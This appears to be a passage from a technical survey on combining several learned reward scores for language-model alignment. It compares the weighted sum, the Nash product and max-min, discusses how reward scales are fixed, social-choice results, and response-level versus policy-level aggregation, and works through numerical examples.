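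Some developers may want to give groups unequal weight in the product, for example by maximising g₁^b₁ · … · gₙ^bₙ with exponents that reflect group size. Matveenko extends the result to this case in *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights, and Implementation of the Nash Bargaining Solution*. The winning policy again has equal gains after rescaling, but the sum must weight each rescaled gain by its exponent, while the minimum uses the rescaled gains without exponents.

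### Shapley, Yaari and scales that come from the solution

These results come from bargaining theory. In 1950 John Nash proposed the product rule for people who bargain over a joint outcome, with the baseline set at what each of them gets if they fail to agree. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, a 1967 preprint of a paper published in 1969, Shapley asked how comparisons of utility between people enter such solutions. He accepted an outcome as the value of a game only if some scaling of the individual utilities makes it "both equitable and efficient", meaning that it makes the scaled utilities equal and maximises their total.

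Shapley's principle covers more than bargaining. Robert Aumann describes the method as giving the players comparison weights, treating the weighted utilities as transferable between players, and computing the value of this simpler game. Nash's bargaining solution is one instance. Matveenko proves that for bargaining with a smooth, strictly curved frontier, the outcomes that meet Shapley's condition are exactly those that maximise the product. He also reports that Yaari (1981), in *Rawls, Edgeworth, Shapley, Nash*, interpreted the two criteria as utilitarian and egalitarian.

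However, a developer can find the divisors g₁\*, …, gₙ\* only by first finding the policy with the highest product. Running the sum or max-min on the rescaled scores then returns a policy the developer already has. Shapley's summary in the 1988 reprint of *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* similarly refers to comparisons of utility that are "implicit in the solution".

The scale also depends on which answers are available. In the earlier example with answers scoring (1, 0) and (0, 2), the policy that maximises the product has gains of 1/2 and 1, so one point of the first score counts as much as two points of the second. If a third answer scoring (0.8, 0.8) is added, the policy that maximises the product mixes it with the second answer and has gains of 2/3 and 1. One point of the first score then counts as much as 1.5 points of the second, although the original answers' scores haven't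 changed.

Guessing a scale and then correcting it may not work. Matveenko studies a procedure for two people that finds the weights under which the current outcome has the highest weighted sum, moves to the outcome where the weighted gains are equal, and repeats. Suppose the achievable frontier is the quarter circle g₁² + g₂² = 1 and the procedure starts at (0.6, 0.8). The weights there are proportional to 0.6 and 0.8, so the procedure moves to (0.8, 0.6). The next round returns to (0.6, 0.8), so the procedure never reaches the outcome that maximises the product, (0.71, 0.71). For frontiers g₁ᵖ + g₂ᵖ = C with p above 1, it converges only when p is below 2. Maximising the product directly avoids this problem, because it is equivalent to maximising the sum of the logarithms of the gains, which is concave. Mandal and Gan use this to compute the policy when the task is fully known.

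Agreement is weak evidence that a scale is correct, because a developer who can change both units and baselines can make the rules agree on many different options. If an option has the highest weighted sum for some positive weights, the developer can multiply each score by its weight and then move the baselines until that option's gains are equal. Moving a baseline changes every option's sum by the same amount, so the option still has the highest sum, and by the first result it wins under all three rules.

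A baseline of 0.65 for the first score made all three rules choose A, and dividing by B's scores made them choose B. Multiplying the second score by 3, then subtracting 0.01 from the first score and 1.10 from the second, makes them choose C. The gains become 0.94 and −0.20 for A, 0.69 and 0.40 for B, and 0.55 and 0.55 for C. C then has the largest minimum, the largest product and the largest sum (1.10, against 1.09 for B and 0.74 for A). The choice of scale therefore needs its own justification.

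### Smooth frontiers and corners

The three rules choose the same policy if the policy with the highest equal-weight sum has equal gains, and on a smooth frontier only if it does. The frontier is the set of Pareto-optimal value vectors. If it has no corners, then near any point away from its ends, a little of one score can be traded for a little of another at the same rate in both directions. At the policy with the highest equal-weight sum, this rate must be one for one, because otherwise a small trade would raise the sum. At the policy with the highest product, giving up 1% of one gain must raise the other by 1%. The same policy can have both the highest sum and the highest product only if 1% of each gain is the same amount, which means that the gains are equal. Max-min then chooses this policy too, because equal gains are sufficient for agreement.

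Rachmilevitch (2023), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution*, writes these conditions for two people dividing a pie, where one receives a share x and the other 1 − x. Their utilities are u(x) and v(1 − x). The sum is highest where u′(x) = v′(1 − x), and the product where u′(x)/u(x) = v′(1 − x)/v(1 − x). If the same x solves both equations, dividing one by the other gives u(x) = v(1 − x).

A cap on KL divergence usually produces a smooth frontier, because different weight ratios lead to different policies, unless the cap is too loose to matter or some combination of the scores is the same for every answer to a prompt. When the frontier is smooth, the equal-weight sum and the product choose the same policy only if that policy gains equally on every score, which would be a coincidence for separately trained reward models.

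Without equal gains, the rules give different points on the frontier. On the stretched quarter circle g₁² + (g₂/2)² = 1, the sum gives (0.45, 1.79), the product gives (0.71, 1.41) and max-min gives (0.89, 0.89). Halving the second score turns this frontier into an ordinary quarter circle, where all three rules give (0.71, 0.71).

In this example, the product's gains lie between those of the other two rules on each score. Rachmilevitch proves that this always happens in his two-person model but can fail with three people. Suppose three answers score (1, 0, 0), (0, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 0.1). The sum always selects the first answer, so the second score averages 0. Max-min makes all three scores average 0.08. The product selects each answer a third of the time, so the second score averages 0.27, much higher than under either of the other rules.

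The three rules can agree without equal gains at a corner of the frontier or in a finite list. Suppose one answer scores (0.9, 0.6) and another scores (0.5, 0.7). Without randomisation, all three rules select the first because it has the higher sum, product and minimum, even though the second answer does better on the second score.

The three rules no longer all agree if the policy can randomise between the two answers. The best policy under the sum or the product still gives the first answer every time, because switching to the second lowers the first score by 0.4 for every 0.1 it adds to the second score. The max-min policy gives the second answer 60% of the time, which makes both average scores 0.66. With two scores and a convex set of achievable averages, the max-min policy can have unequal averages only if no policy could raise the lower one.

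With two scores, an option that maximises both the sum and the minimum also maximises the product, in any set of options. If m is the lower gain and S is the sum, the product is m(S − m), which rises with S, and also rises with m until the two gains are equal. The result does not always hold with three scores. An answer scoring (0.20, 0.20, 0.90) has a higher sum and a higher minimum than one scoring (0.19, 0.50, 0.50), but a lower product (0.036 against 0.048).

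### Special cases

An answer that is best on every score wins under all three rules. This holds in any units and for any baselines that leave its gains positive. It holds even after applying a different increasing function to each score, so the scores don't need a common scale. The same is true of a policy with the highest average on every score.

The rules also agree when the achievable set is convex and symmetric, meaning that reordering the entries of any achievable value vector gives another achievable one. A policy with the highest sum can then be mixed in equal shares with policies that achieve the other reorderings of its gains. The mixture has the same sum and equal gains, so it is optimal under all three rules, though other policies may tie with it on the sum. Two groups with exactly opposite preferences give a symmetric set before any KL cap, but a cap breaks the symmetry if the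 reference policy favours one of the groups.

When every score is either 0 or 1, as with automatic checks on an answer, the product and the minimum are identical. Both are 1 if the answer passes every check and 0 otherwise. The sum is the number of checks passed, so it is highest for an answer that passes everything, if one exists. If none does, all answers tie at 0 under the product and the minimum, while the sum is still highest for the answer that passes the most checks. This applies to single answers. A policy's pass rates can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the rules can disagree again if each score is averaged over answers before the scores are combined.

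Rules that agree on the best answer can still produce different policies when training uses a KL penalty, because the optimal policy depends on how far each answer's score is below the best score. Suppose one answer passes all three checks and another passes two, and the reference policy gives each half the time. Their average scores are 1 and 0.67, while the product and the minimum are 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives the first answer 66% of the time under the average and 88% under the product or the minimum.

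Adding a large constant to every score makes the product behave like the equal-weight sum. For two scores and a constant K,

(K + r₁)(K + r₂) = K² + K(r₁ + r₂) + r₁r₂.

The first term is the same for every answer, and for large K the second dominates the third. If both scores run from 0 to 1, the third term never differs by more than 1 between answers, so the product ranks two answers by their sums whenever those sums differ by more than 1/K. For A, B and C, adding 10 to every score gives products of 112.8, 112.4 and 111.4. The product now selects A, as the sum does, and it switches from B to A once K passes 1.3. The minimum still selects C, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change which answer has the highest minimum.

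Adding a large constant K₁ to the first score and K₂ to the second makes maximising their product close to maximising a weighted sum with weights 1/K₁ and 1/K₂. For example, adding 100 to the first score and 200 to the second gives the first roughly twice the weight. A developer who adds constants only to keep the scores positive may therefore be maximising something close to a weighted sum without realising it.

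### Which conditions guarantee agreement

In the table, an option is again an answer or a policy, and the three rules agree if the same option is among the best under the equal-weight sum, the product and max-min. The rules can disagree even when all the scores share a numerical range, as A, B and C show. They can also agree when the ranges differ, because an answer that is best on every score is best under all three rules even if one score runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100.

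| Condition | Status | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| The option with the highest sum has equal, positive gains | Sufficient | Also necessary on a smooth frontier, away from its ends |
| One option is best on every score | Sufficient | Its gains must be positive |
| The achievable set is convex and symmetric between the scores | Sufficient | Other policies may tie on the sum |
| Scores are 0 or 1 and some answer passes everything | Sufficient | Applies to single answers |
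| The set is convex and each gain is divided by its value under the product's policy | Sufficient | The divisors are available only after solving the problem |
| One option has both the highest sum and the highest minimum | Necessary | Also sufficient with two scores and positive gains |
| The chosen option is Pareto-optimal | Necessary | A, B and C all meet it |
| Every score includes the same large added constant | Neither | The product follows the sum, but the minimum does not |
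| All scores share a numerical range | Neither | A, B and C are a counterexample to sufficiency |

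## What a common scale means for learned reward scores

A common scale has a zero point and a unit, and each must mean the same thing for every score. The three rules depend on these differently, so a change of scale that doesn't affect the choice under one rule can change it under another.

### Moving a zero point and changing a unit

Suppose two reward models give answers A, B and C the scores (0.95, 0.30), (0.70, 0.50) and (0.56, 0.55). Adding 0.3 to each of the second model's scores, or tripling them, would not change how it ranks the answers, but it would change which answer is chosen under some of the combination rules.

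| Second score | Highest sum | Highest product | Highest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A (1.25) | B (0.350) | C (0.55) |
| 0.3 added | A (1.55) | A (0.570) | B (0.70) |
| Tripled | C (2.21) | B (1.050) | A (0.90) |

Adding 0.3 raises every sum equally, so the sum still picks A. It raises A's product by 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 and B's by 0.21, which puts A ahead. Under max-min, the first score is now the lower one for both B and C, and B's is higher than C's.

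Tripling the second score triples every product, so B still has the highest product. C now has the highest sum, because going from B to C lowers the first score by 0.14 and raises the second by 0.15. A's second score, which was the lowest number in the table, becomes 0.90, so max-min now selects A instead of C.

The next table generalises this. One column measures the product's gains from zero, and another measures them from a reference option's scores, which change along with all the other scores.

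| Change | Weighted sum | Product, from zero | Product, from a reference option | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one constant to all scores | Same choice | Can change | Same choice | Same choice |
| Add a separate constant to each score | Same choice | Can change | Same choice | Can change |
| Multiply all scores by one positive factor | Same choice | Same choice | Same choice | Same choice |
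| Multiply each score by its own positive factor | Can change | Same choice | Same choice | Can change |
| Apply one increasing function to all scores | Can change | Can change | Can change | Same choice |
| Apply a separate increasing function to each score | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |

The weighted sum therefore needs comparable units, which its weights can provide. The product needs a meaningful zero for each score but no common unit. Max-min needs comparable levels, because it depends on whether 0.56 on one score is worse than 0.55 on another. The table assumes no KL penalty, since rescaling the scores also changes their size relative to the penalty.

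### What preference data leave open

The comparisons that train a reward model don't fix either part of the scale. Annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, so a developer can add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any predicted preference. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) write this constant as C(x) in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* and point out that any non-linear transformation of the scores is sensitive to it. A trained network does give definite scores, but their level for each prompt comes from details such as the network's starting values, not from the annotators' comparisons.

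Suppose the candidate answers to two prompts have the same preference probabilities as A, B and C, but the second reward model's constant is 0.3 higher for one of the prompts. Max-min then picks C for one prompt and B for the other, although the annotators gave no reason to treat them differently. The weighted sum picks A both times. If the developer averages each score over all prompts before combining the scores, its constants average to a single number, so each score has one unknown zero point instead of one for each prompt.

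The unit of a Bradley–Terry score depends on how consistently the annotators choose. If one answer is better than another by an amount d in a group's own terms, and the group's annotators share a reliability factor c, as described earlier, the reward model learns a gap of cd. Developers cannot determine c and d separately from the comparisons. They can estimate how reliable annotators are relative to each other if one reward function is used for everyone, but if each group has its own function, the group's factor becomes part of the unit of its score.

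The two-answer example from earlier sections, with scores of (1, 0) and (0, 2), could arise in this way. Both groups might care equally about getting their preferred answer, but the first group's annotators choose it 73% of the time and the second group's 88%. The equal-weight sum then always picks the more consistent group's answer, while max-min picks the less consistent group's answer two thirds of the time. The product picks each answer half the time, whatever units the scores use.

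Disagreement within a group has the same effect as inconsistency. A 60–40 split gives a score gap of 0.41 points, however strongly each member feels. Equal score gaps may also differ in importance. If an answer's chance of beating a reference answer rises from 99% to 99.9%, its score rises by 2.3 points, slightly more than if the chance rose from 50% to 90%. Wang and colleagues note that people would see little difference between the 99% and 99.9% answers if the reference answer is already good.

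Zhong and colleagues fix the zero point by assumption. In their model, group m gives an answer the reward θₘ · φ(x, y) + C₀, where φ is a known list of features of the prompt and answer, θₘ contains the group's weights on those features, and C₀ is the shared constant that keeps every reward positive. C₀ cancels from every comparison, so more comparison data would not reveal it. Its value can change the best policy, as in the earlier example, where adding more than 1.3 to every score made the product highest for A instead of B. Zhong and colleagues therefore make all their guarantees conditional on the value they fix.

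Adding the same constant to every group's rewards does not change which policy maximises the weighted sum or the minimum, but max-min still depends on how the developer measures the features. Adding the same vector v to the features of every answer leaves the differences between answers unchanged, so the same weights θₘ fit the comparisons equally well. But each group's rewards change by θₘ · v, which can differ between groups, so a different group may become the worst off.

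### Which comparisons each rule presupposes

Economists studied this problem in the 1970s, with people's utilities in place of reward scores. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, consider a planner who has to turn everyone's utilities into one ranking of at least three options. They require that the ranking of any two options depend only on the utilities of those two (independence). An option must rank higher if it is better for someone and worse for nobody (the Pareto principle). Exchanging people's positions must make no difference (anonymity). They then vary which changes of scale should leave the ranking alone:

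- If each person's utilities can have their own zero but everyone shares a unit, the equal-weight sum is the only rule that meets the conditions.
- If only the order of utility levels has meaning, so that the planner can apply any one increasing function to everybody's utilities, two further conditions single out leximin. Leximin is max-min with ties broken by the second-lowest utility, then the third, and so on. The further conditions are that people who are indifferent between all options have no influence, and that the rule is not the mirror image of leximin, which favours the best-off.
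- If each person has their own zero and their own unit, independence and the Pareto principle already force a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail. Anonymity excludes this, so no rule is left.

Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, adds that without anonymity, comparable differences allow any weighted sum.

Separately trained Bradley–Terry scores fall under the last case because each has its own zero and unit. A developer who applies any of the three rules to them must either add information that the preference data do not contain or give up one of the conditions. Max-min needs only an order of levels, but d'Aspremont and Gevers think that this information is not really easier to obtain once any comparison between people is allowed.

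The product rule avoids the impossibility if each score has a fixed zero and every gain is positive. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, study continuous rankings that stay the same when each person's utility is multiplied by its own positive factor. If all utilities are positive and the ranking meets the strong Pareto principle above, it must rank outcomes by the product of the utilities, each raised to a positive power. If utilities can also be negative, no ranking meets these requirements, and weakening the Pareto principle allows only dictatorship.

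Measuring gains from a reference option also avoids the impossibility, but it violates independence, because the ranking of two options then depends on a third. Nash's bargaining solution, described earlier, avoids it this way.

A shared zero and unit may not be enough if the zero is arbitrary. Roberts gives the example of a rule that ranks the utilities (10, 10) and (8, 14) equally. Adding a constant to everything or rescaling everything must not change the ranking, so (10, 10) must also tie with (9, 12) and (6, 18). The rule therefore cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. The product does become more averse, ranking (10, 10) equal to (8, 12.5), below (9, 11.25) and above (6, 15). This increasing aversion is justified only if zero has a meaning of its own, such as the value of the reference policy.

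### Ways to build a common scale

Developers can transform the scores before combining them. Each transformation replaces the missing comparison with an assumption.

| Transformation | What it makes comparable | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract a reference answer's score | Zero points | The reference answer is equally good on every score |
| Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation | Zero points and units | An average answer is equally good, and a typical difference matters equally, on every score |
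| Map the attainable range to 0–1 | Zero points and units | The worst attainable results are equally bad and the best are equally good |
| Convert to the probability of beating a reference answer | Chances of winning | Equal chances matter equally |
| Convert to ranks | Positions in a list | Equal positions matter equally |

Subtracting a reference answer's score removes the free constant C(x), which is the same for both answers. With the earlier answer D as the reference, scoring (0.65, 0.45), the gains are (0.30, −0.15) for A, (0.05, 0.05) for B and (−0.09, 0.10) for C. Max-min now picks B instead of C. If the reference answer is itself Pareto-optimal, as A and C are, max-min always picks it, because every answer with different scores is worse on at least one of them. A reference answer should therefore leave room for improvement on every score.

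The reference can also differ between scores. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues use variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sample 64 answers per prompt from the model before RLHF and use the estimated 85th percentile of their scores. This step leaves the units unchanged, and comparing levels after it assumes that matching a refusal's harmlessness is as satisfactory as being more helpful than 85% of the model's usual answers.

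**Standardising** also equalises the spread of the scores. If A, B and C are the whole sample, B has both the highest sum (0.24) and the highest minimum (−0.23). The product no longer makes sense because some standardised scores are negative. The developer has to calculate the mean separately for each prompt, since one mean for all prompts leaves the differences in C(x) in place. If all the sampled answers are about equally harmless, dividing by the small standard deviation of their harmlessness scores can make random variation in those scores look as large as real differences in helpfulness.

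**Mapping the range to 0–1** gives A the scores (1, 0), B (0.36, 0.80) and C (0, 1), so B wins under all three rules. Suppose the list also contains an answer E with original scores of (0.56, 0). Nobody should choose E, because C matches it on the first score and beats it on the second. But E widens the range of the second score, which changes the mapped scores to (1, 0.55) for A, (0.36, 0.91) for B and (0, 1) for C. A then wins under all three rules.

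The ends of the range are harder to define for a language model, whose worst possible answers include gibberish and deliberate abuse. A developer could limit the range to policies within a KL cap, but would then have to train two policies for each score to find the ends, one to maximise the score and one to minimise it.

**Converting to probabilities** means applying the logistic function to an answer's gain in score over a reference answer. The result estimates how often annotators would prefer the answer to the reference. If judgements of the different qualities are independent for a given prompt and answer, the product of these probabilities is the probability that the answer beats its reference on every quality. Wang and colleagues base their method on this interpretation and add the logarithms of the probabilities.

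Inconsistent annotators still affect the result. Suppose two groups benefit equally from an answer, but one group's annotators prefer it to the reference 60% of the time and the other's 88%. Max-min treats the first group as worse off, although the only difference may be that its annotators are less careful.

**Converting to ranks** removes differences in consistency as long as they don't change the order of the answers. It also removes the size of the differences between answers. On the second score, the gap of 0.05 between B and C then counts as much as the gap of 0.20 between A and B. The two scores put A, B and C in opposite orders, so their rank totals tie, while max-min on ranks picks B.

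### Voting over all achievable policies

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) extend ranks from a list of answers to the whole set of achievable policies. Rescaling a person's rewards or adding a constant doesn't change their best policy, so observing that policy doesn't show the zero or unit of their reward scale. They therefore use voting rules, which need only each person's order of preference.

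Since there are infinitely many randomised policies, they measure a policy's rank by volume. For a single prompt, each policy is a point in the set of all probability distributions over answers. Its rank for a group is the share of that set's volume that the group likes no better. For tasks with several steps, they use the set of possible long-run frequencies with which a policy takes each action in each situation. Three of their rules are:

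- Max-quantile fairness chooses a policy whose lowest rank across the groups is as high as possible.
- The Borda rule adds up the ranks.
- Approval voting counts the groups for whom the policy's rank is above a threshold, such as 90%.

In the example with scores of (1, 0) and (0, 2), a policy that gives the first answer with probability p has rank p for the first group and 1 − p for the second. Max-quantile fairness sets p = 1/2, and changing the unit of either group's score doesn't affect this. When the possible answers are A, B and C and each score represents one group, max-quantile fairness gives B 83% of the time and A 17%. Both groups then rank the policy above about 56% of all policies. Adding 0.3 to the second score or tripling it doesn't change this result.

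Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always has a rank of at least 1/e, or about 37%, for every group, however many groups there are. The proof uses the centre of the set of policies, which for a single prompt gives every answer the same probability. They acknowledge that this policy can be far from the best because it disregards everyone's preferences. Their algorithm therefore uses binary search to look for the highest rank that all groups can reach, checking at each step whether a linear program has a solution.

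They tested the rules in a simulation where an inspector can visit at most one of five warehouses at each step to prevent incidents. They multiplied each agent's penalties for incidents by a random factor, so the rewards had different units. They compared outcomes after mapping each agent's attainable range to 0–1. The table shows the Gini index averaged over ten random instances. The index is 0 when all agents do equally well.

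| Rule | Five agents, one warehouse each | Ten agents, random sets of warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw returns | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Max-min on raw returns | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Max-quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Max-min probably produced unequal outcomes because the returns were costs. An agent with a large penalty factor had the lowest raw return, so max-min mostly protected that agent, even if others were further from their own best outcome. The comparison did not include the sum or max-min on range-normalised returns, so it is good evidence that unequal units make outcomes worse, but it does not show whether voting works better than rescaling each agent's returns to 0–1.

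By using volume, max-quantile fairness also assumes that two groups are equally well served if the policy has the same rank for both. These ranks depend on which answers are in the list. In the two-answer example, adding an exact copy of the first answer raises that answer's total probability, counting both copies, from 50% to 71%.

Most possible strings of text are gibberish, so almost any sensible policy for a language model would rank near the top for every group, and the ranks would barely distinguish between sensible policies. A developer would have to restrict the vote to a list of candidate answers or policies, so the choice of list would matter. Computation is another obstacle. The simulation had 243 states and six actions, and Alamdari and colleagues think going beyond thousands of agents, states and actions will require better algorithms.

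## Combining scores for each answer or for the policy's averages

### Two orders of averaging

Each answer has a list of scores, r, and a rule, W, combines them into one score. Response-level aggregation maximises E[W(r)], the average combined score of the policy's answers. Policy-level aggregation maximises W(E[r]), the result of applying W to the policy's average scores. In research on multi-objective reinforcement learning, E[W(r)] is called the expected scalarised return (ESR) and W(E[r]) the scalarised expected return (SER). Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, note that both criteria lead to the same policies when W is a weighted sum, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages.

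The lowest score of an answer is never above its first score, so the average lowest score is never above the average first score. The same holds for every other score, and therefore

E[min(r₁, …, rₙ)] ≤ min(E[r₁], …, E[rₙ]).

The two sides are equal only if the same score is lowest, or tied for lowest, for every answer the policy gives. The same inequality holds for the geometric mean because it is concave, with equality only if the scores are in the same proportion for every answer.

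The average of the plain product can exceed the product of the averages. For example, if a policy gives answers scoring (1, 1) and (0, 0) equally often, the average product is 0.5, but the product of the averages is 0.25. The n-th root therefore matters when a developer averages the results over many answers.

### A compromise between two extremes

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, scoring (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The table compares three policies, without a KL penalty.

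| Policy | Value vector | Average of the minimum | Minimum of the averages | Average of the geometric mean | Geometric mean of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first answer | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the compromise | (0.4, 0.4) | **0.4** | 0.4 | **0.4** | 0.4 |
| Each extreme half the time | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | **0.5** | 0 | **0.5** |

Response-level max-min and the response-level product both choose the compromise. At the policy level, both rules choose the even mixture of the extremes.

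Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, give a similar example with three options that score (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). The middle option has the highest product, 16 against 9, but an even mixture of the other two averages 5 on each score, so the product of its averages is 25.

The two levels still give different results with a KL penalty. If the reference policy gives each of the three answers in the table a third of the time and β is 0.1, the best policy gives the compromise 96% of the time under response-level max-min and 16% under policy-level max-min. The result also depends on the form of the product. Response-level training on the geometric mean gives the compromise 96% of the time, while training on the plain product gives it only 71% of the time. Training on the sum of the logarithms gives it every time, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

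### Compromises that no weighted sum selects

With weights that add up to one, the compromise always has a weighted sum of 0.4, while the better of the two extremes has at least 0.5. So maximising a weighted sum never selects the compromise, although it is Pareto-optimal among the three answers. On a graph of the two scores, the compromise lies below the straight line between the extremes.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with both. The mixed site would please clients with different interests but has less to mine in total. If that total is low enough, no pair of mineral prices makes the mixed site the most valuable, so an owner who prefers it must use a non-linear rule.

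This limit affects best-of-N selection, where a developer samples N answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest combined score. Suppose N is 8 and the model gives each of the three answers a third of the time. Choosing the answer whose lowest score is highest returns the compromise whenever the sample contains it, which is 96% of the time. A weighted sum can return the compromise only if at least one extreme is missing from the sample, and it does so at most 4% of the time, whatever the weights.

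The same limit applies to deterministic policies. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2023) gives the example of a taxi with time for three rides in one neighbourhood, two in another, or one in each. These options score (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and no weights make the balanced option best.

Randomisation removes the limit for policy-level averages. The even mixture of the extremes beats the compromise on both averages, so always giving the compromise is no longer Pareto-optimal. The set of achievable averages is now convex, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum, though other policies may tie with it. The geometric reason is the same as for the max-min policy. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) contains a related result for decision-makers who trade performance against fairness, where randomising improves the available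 trade-offs exactly when the frontier of deterministic policies has such a dent.

*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, in tasks judged by long-run averages, for any strictly increasing rule for combining K objectives, an optimal policy can be written as a mixture of at most K deterministic policies. With two scores, it is therefore enough to choose at random between at most two deterministic policies, with suitable probabilities.

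### An acceptable answer every time or a fair average

Every answer from the even mixture scores 0 for some person or on some quality. For this reason, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, combine the scores for each answer. They don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every episode and balanced only on average.

Roijers and colleagues recommend the policy-level criterion when people use a policy many times and its rewards accumulate, and the response-level criterion otherwise. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) illustrates the second case with a medical treatment that trades a cure against side effects. Each patient cares about their own outcome, and a good average over all patients doesn't help a patient who did badly.

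If the scores measure different qualities of an answer, this reasoning favours combining them for each answer. A model that gives dangerous instructions half the time and useless refusals the other half could average 0.5 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, but the refusals would not undo the harm done by the instructions.

The case is less clear for groups of people. A reader usually belongs to one group, and under the even mixture each group averages 0.5 instead of 0.4. If people judge a policy by its average score, response-level max-min therefore leaves both groups worse off than the mixture would. The loss can be large. If three answers score (0.95, 0.05), (0.05, 0.95) and (0.06, 0.06), response-level max-min picks the third and gives each group 0.06, while an even mixture of the first two would give each group an average of 0.5. The response-level product avoids this mistake, because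 the first two answers each have a product of 0.0475 and the third has only 0.0036.

People may still prefer the compromise because they dislike gambling on the quality of an answer, or because both groups will read the same text. Kim, Suh and colleagues offer an objective that can express this dislike, G(E[F(r)]), where F transforms the scores of each outcome before averaging and G combines the averages. If F takes the square root of each score, the even mixture still averages 0.5 for each group, while the compromise rises to 0.63, so the compromise wins when G is the minimum. A developer can thus choose F to reflect how much people dislike variation and G to reflect how much inequality between groups matters, whereas taking the minimum score for each response fixes both together.

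Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model a language model that serves two clusters of users with mostly opposite preferences and can ask a few questions before it answers. They measure welfare after each user receives an answer, so the welfare of a randomised response is the average over the responses it might produce. At least one of those responses must be as good as the average, so the language model gains nothing by randomising. The best response caters entirely to the user's more likely cluster unless the welfare measure gives more weight to badly served users, in which case it can combine features that suit each cluster.

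### Aggregating prompt by prompt

A developer can also average each score over the policy's answers to a prompt, combine those averages, and then average the results over prompts. This method maximises E_x[W(E_y[r(x, y)])], where r(x, y) is the list of scores for an answer, E_y averages over the policy's answers to a given prompt, W combines the averaged scores, and E_x averages over prompts. For max-min, the result always lies between the response-level and policy-level values.

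Suppose two prompts, one about medicine and one about politics, are equally common, and each has answers scoring (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) for two groups.

| Policy | Response-level minimum | Prompt-level minimum | Policy-level minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the compromise | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A coin toss between the extremes on every prompt | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The first group's answer on medicine, the second's on politics | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

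Policy-level max-min ranks the last two policies equally. But under the last one, the first group never gets a politics answer it likes, and a member who asks only about politics always gets a score of 0. Prompt-level max-min rules this out, but it also rules out reasonable trades, such as deferring to each group on the subjects it cares about most.

With a KL penalty, the prompt-level problem separates into one small problem per prompt. The earlier method of finding max-min weights from stored scores can then find separate weights for each prompt. But the minimum for a prompt also depends on that prompt's unknown constants, so prompt-level max-min needs more information about the scale than policy-level max-min.

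### Which version is harder to optimise

The response-level version is simpler for a language model that gives one scored answer per prompt. The combined score is a single reward, so a developer can use it in ordinary RLHF, as Williams does. The policy-level version needs estimates of the policy's averages, and each score's influence changes with those averages.

In tasks where rewards add up over many steps, the response-level version becomes the harder one. Fan and colleagues prove that maximising expected Nash welfare is APX-hard, even when the states and actions fit in a small table and nothing is random. This means that, for some fixed factor, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within that factor of the best, unless P = NP.

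Fan and colleagues' proof turns a known hard problem, dividing indivisible items among people, into a reinforcement learning task. Each step presents one item, each action gives it to one person, and that person's total rises by the value they place on it. A near-optimal policy would therefore produce a near-optimal division. The policy-level version is easier because it uses averages, where giving someone an item with probability one half counts as giving them half the item, so the items become divisible. Fan and colleagues cite earlier work that solves this version efficiently.

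The response-level version also needs a record of what each person has already received. In the example from Kim, Suh and colleagues, the middle option (4, 4) has the highest product. If earlier steps have already earned (2, 0), the possible totals become (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9), with products of 11, 24 and 27, so the third option is now best. The same problem would arise in conversations if a developer summed each score across successive answers before combining the totals.

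Fan and colleagues adapt Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action in each state. Their Welfare Q-Learning keeps a separate estimate for each score. It adds each estimate to the reward already earned on that score in the episode, then chooses the action whose totals have the highest Nash welfare.

Their proof doesn't establish that the estimates always converge, because it relies on each update bringing any two tables of estimates closer together, which isn't true in general. Suppose a table gives two actions the estimates (2, 1) and (1, 2.1). The second has the higher product, so the update uses (1, 2.1). If another table has 2.2 in place of 2, the first action has the higher product and the update uses (2.2, 1). The tables differed by 0.2, but the vectors used in the update differ by 1.2, so with a discount factor near one the update moves the tables further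 apart. The algorithm may still converge on many tasks.

They tested Welfare Q-Learning in two simulated grid worlds, averaging results over 50 runs. In one, a taxi served several routes, and in the other, an agent gathered gold, gems and swords. Welfare Q-Learning reached the highest Nash welfare in both. The best weighted sum from a grid search had the lowest Nash welfare in the taxi task, because no weights produced deliveries on every route. A policy that rotated between specialists for each route or resource type scored nearly as high as Welfare Q-Learning in the taxi task but did worse at gathering, where it passed by useful resources while pursuing another type.

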